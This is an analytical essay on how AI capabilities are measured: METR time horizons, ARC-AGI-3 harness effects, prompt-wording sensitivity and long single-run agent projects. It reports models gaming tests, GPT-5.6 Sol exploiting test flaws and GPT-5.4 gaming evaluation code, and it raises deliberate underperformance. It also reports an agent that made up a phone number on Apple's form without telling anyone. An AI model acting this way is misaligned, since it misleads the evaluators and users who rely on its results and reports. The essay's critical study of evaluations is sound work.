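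METR is also unsure how long its longest tasks take people. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. Cotra (2026) gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, though she works at METR and regards its software tasks as among the best available. She had predicted in January that the leading horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and she concluded from the new estimate, though noisy, that she had been too conservative.

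With so little data at the top, choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are thin. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. In February, before the correction, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. A 20% change is small beside an interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the newest models largely determine whether progress appears to be speeding up.

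### Runs in which the model cheated

The scoring of cheating runs had a far larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026. A cheating run is one in which the model gets its passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the job. R&D World reports that METR detected more of this from Sol than from any public model it had evaluated. METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three rules:

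| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard practice is to count them as failures, but it does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

Each rule assumes something different about what Sol would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol could not have done those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh, since a model can take a shortcut on a task it could solve. Counting them as successes gives credit for the wrong ability, much as VR-Bench did when it accepted routes through walls. Discarding them would be fair only if the tasks Sol cheated on were otherwise like the rest. METR says that this rule left it with no data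 for several informative long tasks, and these were the tasks it needed to determine the upper part of the curve.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant of these for someone who wants work done, because a faked result is no use to them. It is less useful for assessing how dangerous Sol might be, since it could be well below what the model can do. To narrow the range, testers would have to close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks.

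Earlier models had raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count, though it is an AI-generated news item and so a weak source. Counting exploits multiplies GPT-5.4's horizon by 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares Sol's result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

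### Half the time is not dependable

A model that fails half the time is of limited use to someone who can't easily check its work. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) points out that the horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate, although they have grown at a similar pace. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

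METR replies that the two horizons follow very similar trends and that it expects horizons at stricter success rates to do the same. This is a reasonable answer about the pace of progress. If both horizons double every four months, GPT-5's successors would need about ten months to do at 80% what GPT-5 did at 50%. METR's reply doesn't help someone deciding which tasks to give a model today, for whom the 80% figure is more useful.

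Even an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs, but METR says that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately. The curve that passes through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons reaches 99% at a task length of about 29 seconds. METR would need many tasks that short, people's times on them would be hard to measure, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely. The 29 seconds is only an extrapolation, so it shouldn't be read as a fact about GPT-5.

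### Whether human time measures difficulty

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care put into METR's tasks but objected to rating their difficulty by how long people take. One of his examples, a payment-processing program, takes human experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write. Its 3,000-word specification is full of rules about time zones and currencies. A person may spend many of those hours reading and typing, which a language model does very quickly.

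The relation between human time and difficulty for AI is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose at a fairly steady rate outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the easier range between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, so part of that rise may reflect the uneven scale more than improvement in the models.

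The human times could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its testers lack the background a professional would have in their own job. But METR also leaves out failed attempts, and people who gave up might have needed longer than those who finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

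These errors affect the growth rate much less, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same, but an error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have used stronger testers on harder tasks, and METR has not published the data needed to check.

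Changing the tasks can alter the trend as well. The horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the original suite, and every 131 days on the enlarged one. The change lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both suites and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. With only seven models, this ratio is rough, but it suggests that joining old and new results into a single line would distort the trend.

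### From test tasks to other work

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and does not claim that a horizon on software tasks holds for other tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons in other domains, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons were quite different, and many of the data were less solid than those for software.

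*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems. It describes the resulting horizons as summaries of that benchmark that depend on the choice of problems and human times. A curve based on a different theory of how success declines ranked the models much the same way, so a good fit is not evidence that the logistic curve describes how models fail.

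Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they don't require dealing with other people. In its own studies, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* tries to measure the gap with records of real work inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's 80% horizons to the same models gives values 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code. An employee who knows the code may finish the same job in perhaps a tenth of the time, so the job can count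 as much longer on METR's scale. A tenfold difference in timing would still leave METR's horizons three or four times as long as Naam's.

Naam adds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks is growing much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The growth rate depends heavily on which success rate defines the horizon. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. If we fit METR's kind of curve to each month's results, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the October curve is flatter. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values lie outside the range of the data. But these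 estimates are consistent with Naam's figure for OpenAI and suggest how he and METR could both be right about the pace of progress.

OpenAI's figures also vary a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. These differences are much larger than the 11 points between the two task lengths. At OpenAI, the type of job is therefore a better guide than its length to whether an agent will finish it.

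### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR announced in January that it was working on harder tasks and released them in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially.

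Longer tasks address the main fault of the old suite, which had too few tasks that were hard for strong models. But they won't make the horizon precise again on their own. METR would have to pay each person who attempts a new 40-hour task for a week of work, so measured human times are likely to stay scarce for the longest tasks, where they matter most. Longer tasks also don't settle how to count runs in which a model cheats.

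The open-ended tasks instead test judgment, which a program can't easily score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor, who favours tasks of this kind in work on open-world evaluations, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results.

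## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

METR adjusts its harness to each model before measuring a time horizon. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes puzzle benchmarks for AI, had preferred to give every model the same minimal harness. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in that harness and in one that uses OpenAI's own features. On the same set of games, Astra scored 62.7% in the minimal harness and 99.9% in the other.

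### Games without instructions

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the foundation released in March 2026. Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The model presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, sees what changes and chooses its next action. It is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win, so it must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

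According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this selection rule and doesn't describe a typical person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from logs of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

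The scoring rule rewards efficiency. For each level, the foundation takes the number of actions h used by the median person among those who completed it. A model that completes the level in m actions scores

min(1.15, h/m)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline to complete a level gets 25% of the credit for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

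In a five-level game, a model could therefore score 40% by finishing the first three levels at human pace and then getting stuck, or by finishing all five with about 1.6 times as many actions as the baseline, so the score is not a success rate. Only actions in the game count. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, a model can reason for any length of time between actions without lowering its score, whereas the human testers had to stop after 30 minutes.

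To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that late would earn less than 4% anyway. But the levels come in sequence, so a model stopped on the second of five also loses its chance at the last three, which carry 80% of the weight.

### Twelve runs of one model

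Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at launch, with a score of 0.50% according to the paper's revised version of April 2026. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize had little time to run that test and used only one reasoning setting, High. The reasoning setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

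These scores come from 55 games that the foundation does not publish. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for Astra on the same set, at six reasoning settings in each of two harnesses:

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
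| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than average several, so small differences in the table mean little. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, and one run of each can't show whether this was luck. The difference between the harnesses is much more reliable, because Astra scored more than 35 points higher with the Provider Adapter at every setting.

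### What the second harness adds

In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only any notes it writes in its visible replies. According to OpenAI's July article, ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, which might include the move that had revealed a rule.

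The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. When OpenAI turned them on for Sol in July, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output tokens fell to a sixth of the earlier number.

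In games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the adapter. In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, some critics blamed failures on output limits that were too small. With the adapter, Astra did better even though it produced less output, because it didn't have to keep repeating work.

ARC Prize did not test the two features separately. With reasoning set to "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting really turns private reasoning off, there was little of it to preserve, so most of the improvement must have come from better handling of the game's history.

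### Which score compares models

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same interface. It also argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

The foundation has another reason to distrust special harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited some games, so the score partly measured its designers' skill.

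This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, whose features OpenAI built for long conversations in general. An identical interface also doesn't handicap every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it may hurt them more than it would hurt a model trained to write everything down. The Standard harness compares models under its own conditions, and they could rank differently under others.

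The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its results table lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, and a footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the comparison with Sol, which ran on the Standard harness, and admits that its own launch coverage had repeated it. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, still an enormous improvement over Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's own July experiment had suggested that Sol would score far above 7.8% with the same two features.

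Even comparing Astra's 62.7% with Opus 5's 30.16% is not perfectly fair, because Astra's score comes from its maximum setting. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at High, where Astra scored 54.8%. The two companies' "high" settings may also use quite different amounts of computation.

Critics also questioned how OpenAI selects its figures. The Next Web, citing Fortune, reports that five figures in the launch post changed after publication, and that an earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Both 98.6% and 99.9% appear in ARC Prize's table, and OpenAI states that it reports the best result at any setting. That choice added 1.3 points, compared with about 37 from the choice of harness.

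The Next Web writes that OpenAI declared the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize replied that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It also points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

ARC Prize found that Astra was more efficient than people by the benchmark's own measure. In the adapter at the maximum setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is demanding in one respect, because it excludes everyone who failed the level. But the comparison covers only actions, not cost. That run cost about $315 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

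### Which score shows what a model can do

The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can achieve, because developers can turn on the same features and build such a system themselves. The 62.7% score is a lower bound, which the other harness exceeded on the day ARC Prize published it.

The 30.16% for Opus 5 was probably also a low estimate of what that model could do. NVIDIA ran Opus 5 in AVO, an agent system NVIDIA had first used for long programming jobs. AVO has persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it stops making progress. In AVO, Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%.

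NVIDIA warns that this is not a controlled comparison with the 30%, because the reasoning setting, harness and games all differed. ARC Prize never accepts scores on the public games as evidence of progress, since developers can study those games in advance. To demonstrate this, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's documents are also inconsistent about whether the public games are easier or harder than the 55 unpublished ones. It is therefore unknown how Opus 5 would do in AVO on games that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen.

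A later harness could hardly raise Astra's score of 99.9%, but only because the scale ends at 100%. Astra might still learn to win in fewer actions or play much harder games, but its score would barely change. In another ARC Prize test, the model could run code, and it wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. Neither of Astra's two scores sets a limit on what such systems might do. A model may also underperform deliberately, and a failed test alone cannot rule this out.

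### One question in several wordings

Like the harness, the wording of a request can affect results, as it did for Veo 3's symmetry patterns. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models, mostly older ones, on factual and mathematical questions. A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. The researchers turned off random word choice so that any differences in the answers would come from the wording.

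They then calculated two kinds of accuracy. Any-wording accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording, and all-wordings accuracy is the share it answers correctly in every wording. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly. With six wordings per question, its any-wording accuracy would be almost 100% and its all-wordings accuracy 53%. With twelve, its all-wordings accuracy would fall to 28%. In practice, a model that gets one wording of a question wrong is usually more likely to get the others wrong too, which narrows the gap between the two figures. Still, neither figure is very informative unless the reader knows how many wordings the testers tried.

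Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. The verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across all wordings for up to 23% of questions, and the model's answers conflicted in up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases.

Some of this may come from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked had exactly the same meaning. If 4% of paraphrases were faulty, about 18% of sets of five would contain at least one. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions. On GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the wordings than on the original. The original wording may have been in their training data.

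The researchers treat any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper bound on what a model knows. An untried wording might produce more correct answers, so it is better to treat the figure as the best result so far. The all-wordings figure matters more to a user who doesn't know which wording will work.

A scoring fault can also look like an effect of the prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to reason before answering multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which is unrelated to ARC Prize. Measured accuracy fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. The scoring program read only the first character of each reply, which was now usually the start of a sentence. When they rescored the same replies by looking for the final answer, most of the drop disappeared.

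### The best of many answers

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, asked how much better a user could do with several models and several attempts. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. Compared with the top model on each benchmark, an ideal selector that chose the best model for each question reduced the error rate by an average of 54%. Choosing the best answer from several runs as well reduced it by 82%.

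The paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance", but the 82% is a reduction in errors. The 54% is also a reduction in errors. Using the best model for each question raised average accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%, so the average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, or by only 36%. The 54% is higher because it averages the reductions on each benchmark, so benchmarks with very few errors left count as much as the others. On one Python test, a rise from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% reduction.

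Fowler and colleagues do correct for a subtler exaggeration, which comes from selecting models on the basis of lucky runs. If 21 models each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the luckiest would get about eight of its ten runs right, and a selector relying on those runs would overestimate that model's future accuracy as 80%. The researchers estimate that this kind of error can inflate accuracy by up to 8.7% and use statistical models to remove it.

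The paper's claim that people could do this selection today is harder to defend. The selector picks the best model for each question using every model's true chance of success on it, which a real system would have to predict from the question alone. The 82% figure also assumes a judge that recognises a correct answer every time, at no cost, which on most questions amounts to having the answer already. If 21 models all guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, and the judge would give the group credit for it.

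Eleven of the 16 benchmarks involve programming or work at a computer terminal, where users can often write tests to check a result. But an imperfect test limits the benefit of more attempts. Suppose 5% of a model's programs for a task are correct, and the test passes all of those and 10% of the faulty ones. Then only about a third of the programs that pass are correct, however many the model writes.

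## Agents given one long job: a C compiler, a published app and two research projects

When one attempt at a task takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, evaluators usually have to judge a model on a single run. Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers should run more of these open-world evaluations. They survey ten examples from February 2025 to March 2026, including agents that played a Pokémon game, ran an office shop and wrote a web browser. The costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars.

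### The case for a single long run

The argument begins with the fact that benchmark designers have to specify each task exactly and write a program to mark the answers. A company can then train a model on very similar tasks, rewarding it whenever the program accepts its answer, and some software platforms are already used for both testing and training. The model may become very good at such tasks without improving as much at jobs with vague instructions and no automatic marking. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, which found that project maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass its tests.

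Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is. An evaluator with hundreds of tasks to run can't spend much on any of them or step in whenever a CAPTCHA blocks the agent. Most teams can't afford to repeat a very long job. A hundred runs of the compiler project described below would cost about $2 million.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore seek early warning of what agents can do under favourable conditions, before it becomes cheap and common, rather than a measure of average performance. One well-documented success can provide that warning. They call this eliciting an upper bound, which is confusing because a success establishes a lower bound on what agents can do.

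Tests that give an agent one long job have several weaknesses. Another team can't easily repeat a run, especially one that uses the live internet, where a later agent may find a solution that an earlier one had to work out. If two models get one run each, the better result may be due to chance. When people help the agent, it is hard to tell how much it did itself. Judging the result takes experts, and the logs of one job can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may miss important events. How much these weaknesses matter depends on the claim. For example, chance variation can make a ranking of models unreliable, but it doesn't change the fact that an agent succeeded in a particular run.

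### A compiler for $20,000

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes one of the best-known of these projects. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write one for the C language that could compile the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system.

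Sixteen copies of the model worked in parallel on shared code, each in its own isolated environment. A simple loop started a new session whenever one ended. No agent directed the others. Each claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions and wrote 100,000 lines of Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000.

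The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor. It also compiles several large databases and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" of GCC, an established free compiler. The agents had no internet access, so they could not download an existing compiler, although Opus 4.6's training data presumably included the source code of several.

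The finished compiler still relies partly on GCC. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it hands this stage to GCC. The agents had also begun to write an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces together, but these were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration video.

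The other help came during development. A test suite contains hundreds of separate tests, so each agent can work on a different failure. But compiling the kernel is one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the problem was in those files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. This let different agents work on different bugs.

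This method requires a correct compiler to compare with, and most new software has no such reference. A person also had to think of it. Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the feedback the agents received. When new features began to break old ones, he built a system that checked each change. The $20,000 doesn't include his time. The project shows what Opus 4.6 can do when an expert designs its tests.

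Carlini himself reports that the compiler fails on some projects. The programs it produces with all optimizations on run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations off. Its Rust code is reasonable but well below expert standard. He tried hard to fix several of these problems but had only partial success, because the agents' changes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

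That is a claim about the best result any method could get from Opus 4.6, and it rests on one person's attempts with one harness. Results from earlier models give it some support, since Carlini had set the same project throughout the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Comparing models on the same job gives a rough measure of progress, though Carlini doesn't report the budgets or number of runs for the earlier attempts.

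### Why admirers and critics disagreed

On the day Carlini published his account, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called it the most convincing story so far about what Opus 4.6 could do. Later that month, Willison reported that Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM and Clang compiler projects, had reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Other people posted complaints on the project's public page, the first of which was that the compiler failed on "hello world", the one-line program beginners start with.

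Both reports can be true, because the Linux kernel doesn't use the standard C library, whereas "hello world" needs the compiler to find that library's files on the user's machine. An ordinary user would notice within a minute if the compiler couldn't find those files, however well it handled the kernel.

Kapoor and colleagues say the two sides disagreed because they judged the compiler by different standards. Admirers compared it with what agents had managed before and saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. People reacted similarly to a web browser that hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents wrote for the software company Cursor. The browser had over a million lines of code and could display simple sites, but users complained that they could not get it to build or start properly.

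Kapoor and colleagues partly blame the two projects for not saying clearly what they were measuring. This is a little hard on Carlini, who wrote that he wanted to find out what models can "just barely achieve". But "a compiler that builds Linux" sounds like a product, and many readers probably took it for one. The two sides could agree on every fact about the compiler. It is strong evidence that agents can make progress for two weeks on a well-specified job with excellent tests, but much weaker evidence that they can write software other people can depend on.

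### An app in Apple's store

Kapoor and colleagues ran their own experiment to test the parts of software work that involve little coding. They asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. To publish an app, a developer has to obtain signing certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in compliance forms, prepare screenshots and deal with Apple's reviewers.

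The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for long tasks. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers spent about eight hours and $50 on setup, and did two dry runs that ended before any contact with Apple. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it.

In 45 minutes, and for about $25, the agent wrote an app for breathing exercises, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted everything to Apple. Apple took ten days to approve the app. The researchers had set the agent to check for a reply every five minutes, and these checks cost about $975, bringing the total to roughly $1,000.

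At first, the agent's waiting cost $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Without being told to save money, the agent began handing the checks to subagents (separate copies that didn't have to reread the whole history) and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost to $3 an hour.

People stepped in five times. Four of the interventions involved Apple's rules or the test equipment. Apple prevents software from clicking on sensitive windows, such as those that confirm a login, so a person had to click on those. The researchers also had to approve the release and restart OpenClaw after a crash. Counting the crash as an equipment fault was a judgment call, as they acknowledge, because someone who uses OpenClaw for real work will have to deal with its crashes too.

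The fifth intervention was avoidable. The agent could not find the login details it had received earlier and asked for help. A team member suggested that it reuse them. The agent then found an access key in the expected place and carried on without logging in.

The agent also needed a telephone number for Apple's form. This time it didn't ask anyone but made up a number from a range reserved for fiction, and the researchers noticed only when they went through the logs later. They suspect that their warning about unnecessary requests may have encouraged this. It is probably the most worrying event of the run for anyone thinking of using such an agent, because nobody could have predicted that the agent would ask for help with one missing detail and invent another.

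The published app works, and Apple approved it even though its sound switch does nothing and the screenshot in its store listing has obvious formatting errors.

A test that checked only whether the app was published would have recorded a pass and missed the false number, the switch that didn't work and the $975 spent on waiting. An automatic benchmark with nobody available to help might well have recorded a fail, because the agent would have got stuck at a window that Apple lets only humans click. Either score would have depended on whether the test allowed outside help, and would have been a poor measure of the agent's ability to prepare and submit an app.

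The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before they published it, because they feared that spammers would soon submit thousands of apps. One success justifies this warning, because even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, building and submitting would cost about $250 per published app, and checking for replies once a day would add very little. But a company that wanted to rely on such an agent for its own apps would need to know the success rate, and a single run isn't enough to estimate it.

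### Two research questions

The same group then tried a much less defined job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not have found the answers online. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper. The researchers who had written the paper, after months on the same problem, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

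One question was whether people can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model for tables of data is losing accuracy because new data differ from the old. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw. It had a $3,000 API budget, rented processors for its experiments and five days to work, which the researchers later extended to six.

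The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. One agent also repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing folder. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected an agent to hit errors it could not resolve. The only technical fault that required human help was a known bug in OpenClaw. The researchers also intervened to extend the deadline and to ask for more readable drafts.

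On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality scored 2 and the one on the alarm scored 1. Both were too long for the conference to consider. David Africa, who reviewed the first, found the choice of traits arbitrary. He also thought the main measure might be circular, because the agent had trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words. He saw some value in a finding that a model can pick up the style of a misbehaving model without its harmful behaviour.

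The other review, by Viet Nguyen, called one of the agent's conclusions a "huge leap". The agent had tried several signals from inside the model as possible alarms, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen added that, in his own experience, the signals it tested don't work. The agent's results were apparently right, but it drew far too broad a conclusion from them, as people do when they decide that a model lacks an ability because a few prompts failed.

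The logs show how the agents arrived at such weak papers. The agent working on personality planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours after small tests, and never changed course in the remaining 100-plus hours. Both had access to AI reviewers, and the reviewers they ran themselves never recommended acceptance. The criticism called for a different experiment, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might be good enough to train better research agents, but they also note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

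### How much the two rejections show

Each agent left more than half of its API budget unspent, so lack of money can't explain the two rejections. An inability to run the experiments can't explain them either. Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about the alarm to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check whether OpenClaw was the cause. This agent spent its budget too quickly, using up all $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It found a more realistic dataset, but its paper again relied on experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

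Reviewer bias is harder to rule out. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own solutions to the same questions, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The reviews give specific reasons, and the faults they describe seem real. But a blind comparison would have helped. Without knowing which papers came from agents, the same reviewers could have also graded papers by human researchers who had six days for the same questions. If the human papers had also scored 1 or 2, that would suggest the low scores had more to do with the deadline than with AI.

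Kirgis and colleagues contrast these results with the app, which an older Claude model had published using the same harness. They infer that agents can handle engineering but struggle with some kinds of open-ended research. This is plausible, but the jobs differed in more than their openness:

| Job | Checks available during the work | Final judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Test suites, and GCC for comparison | Carlini and the public | Builds Linux with some help from GCC, but can't replace it |
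| iPhone app | Apple's forms and programming tools | Apple's reviewers | Published, with a dead sound switch |
| Paper on personality traits | AI reviewers | Authors of the original paper | Rejected, 2 out of 6 |
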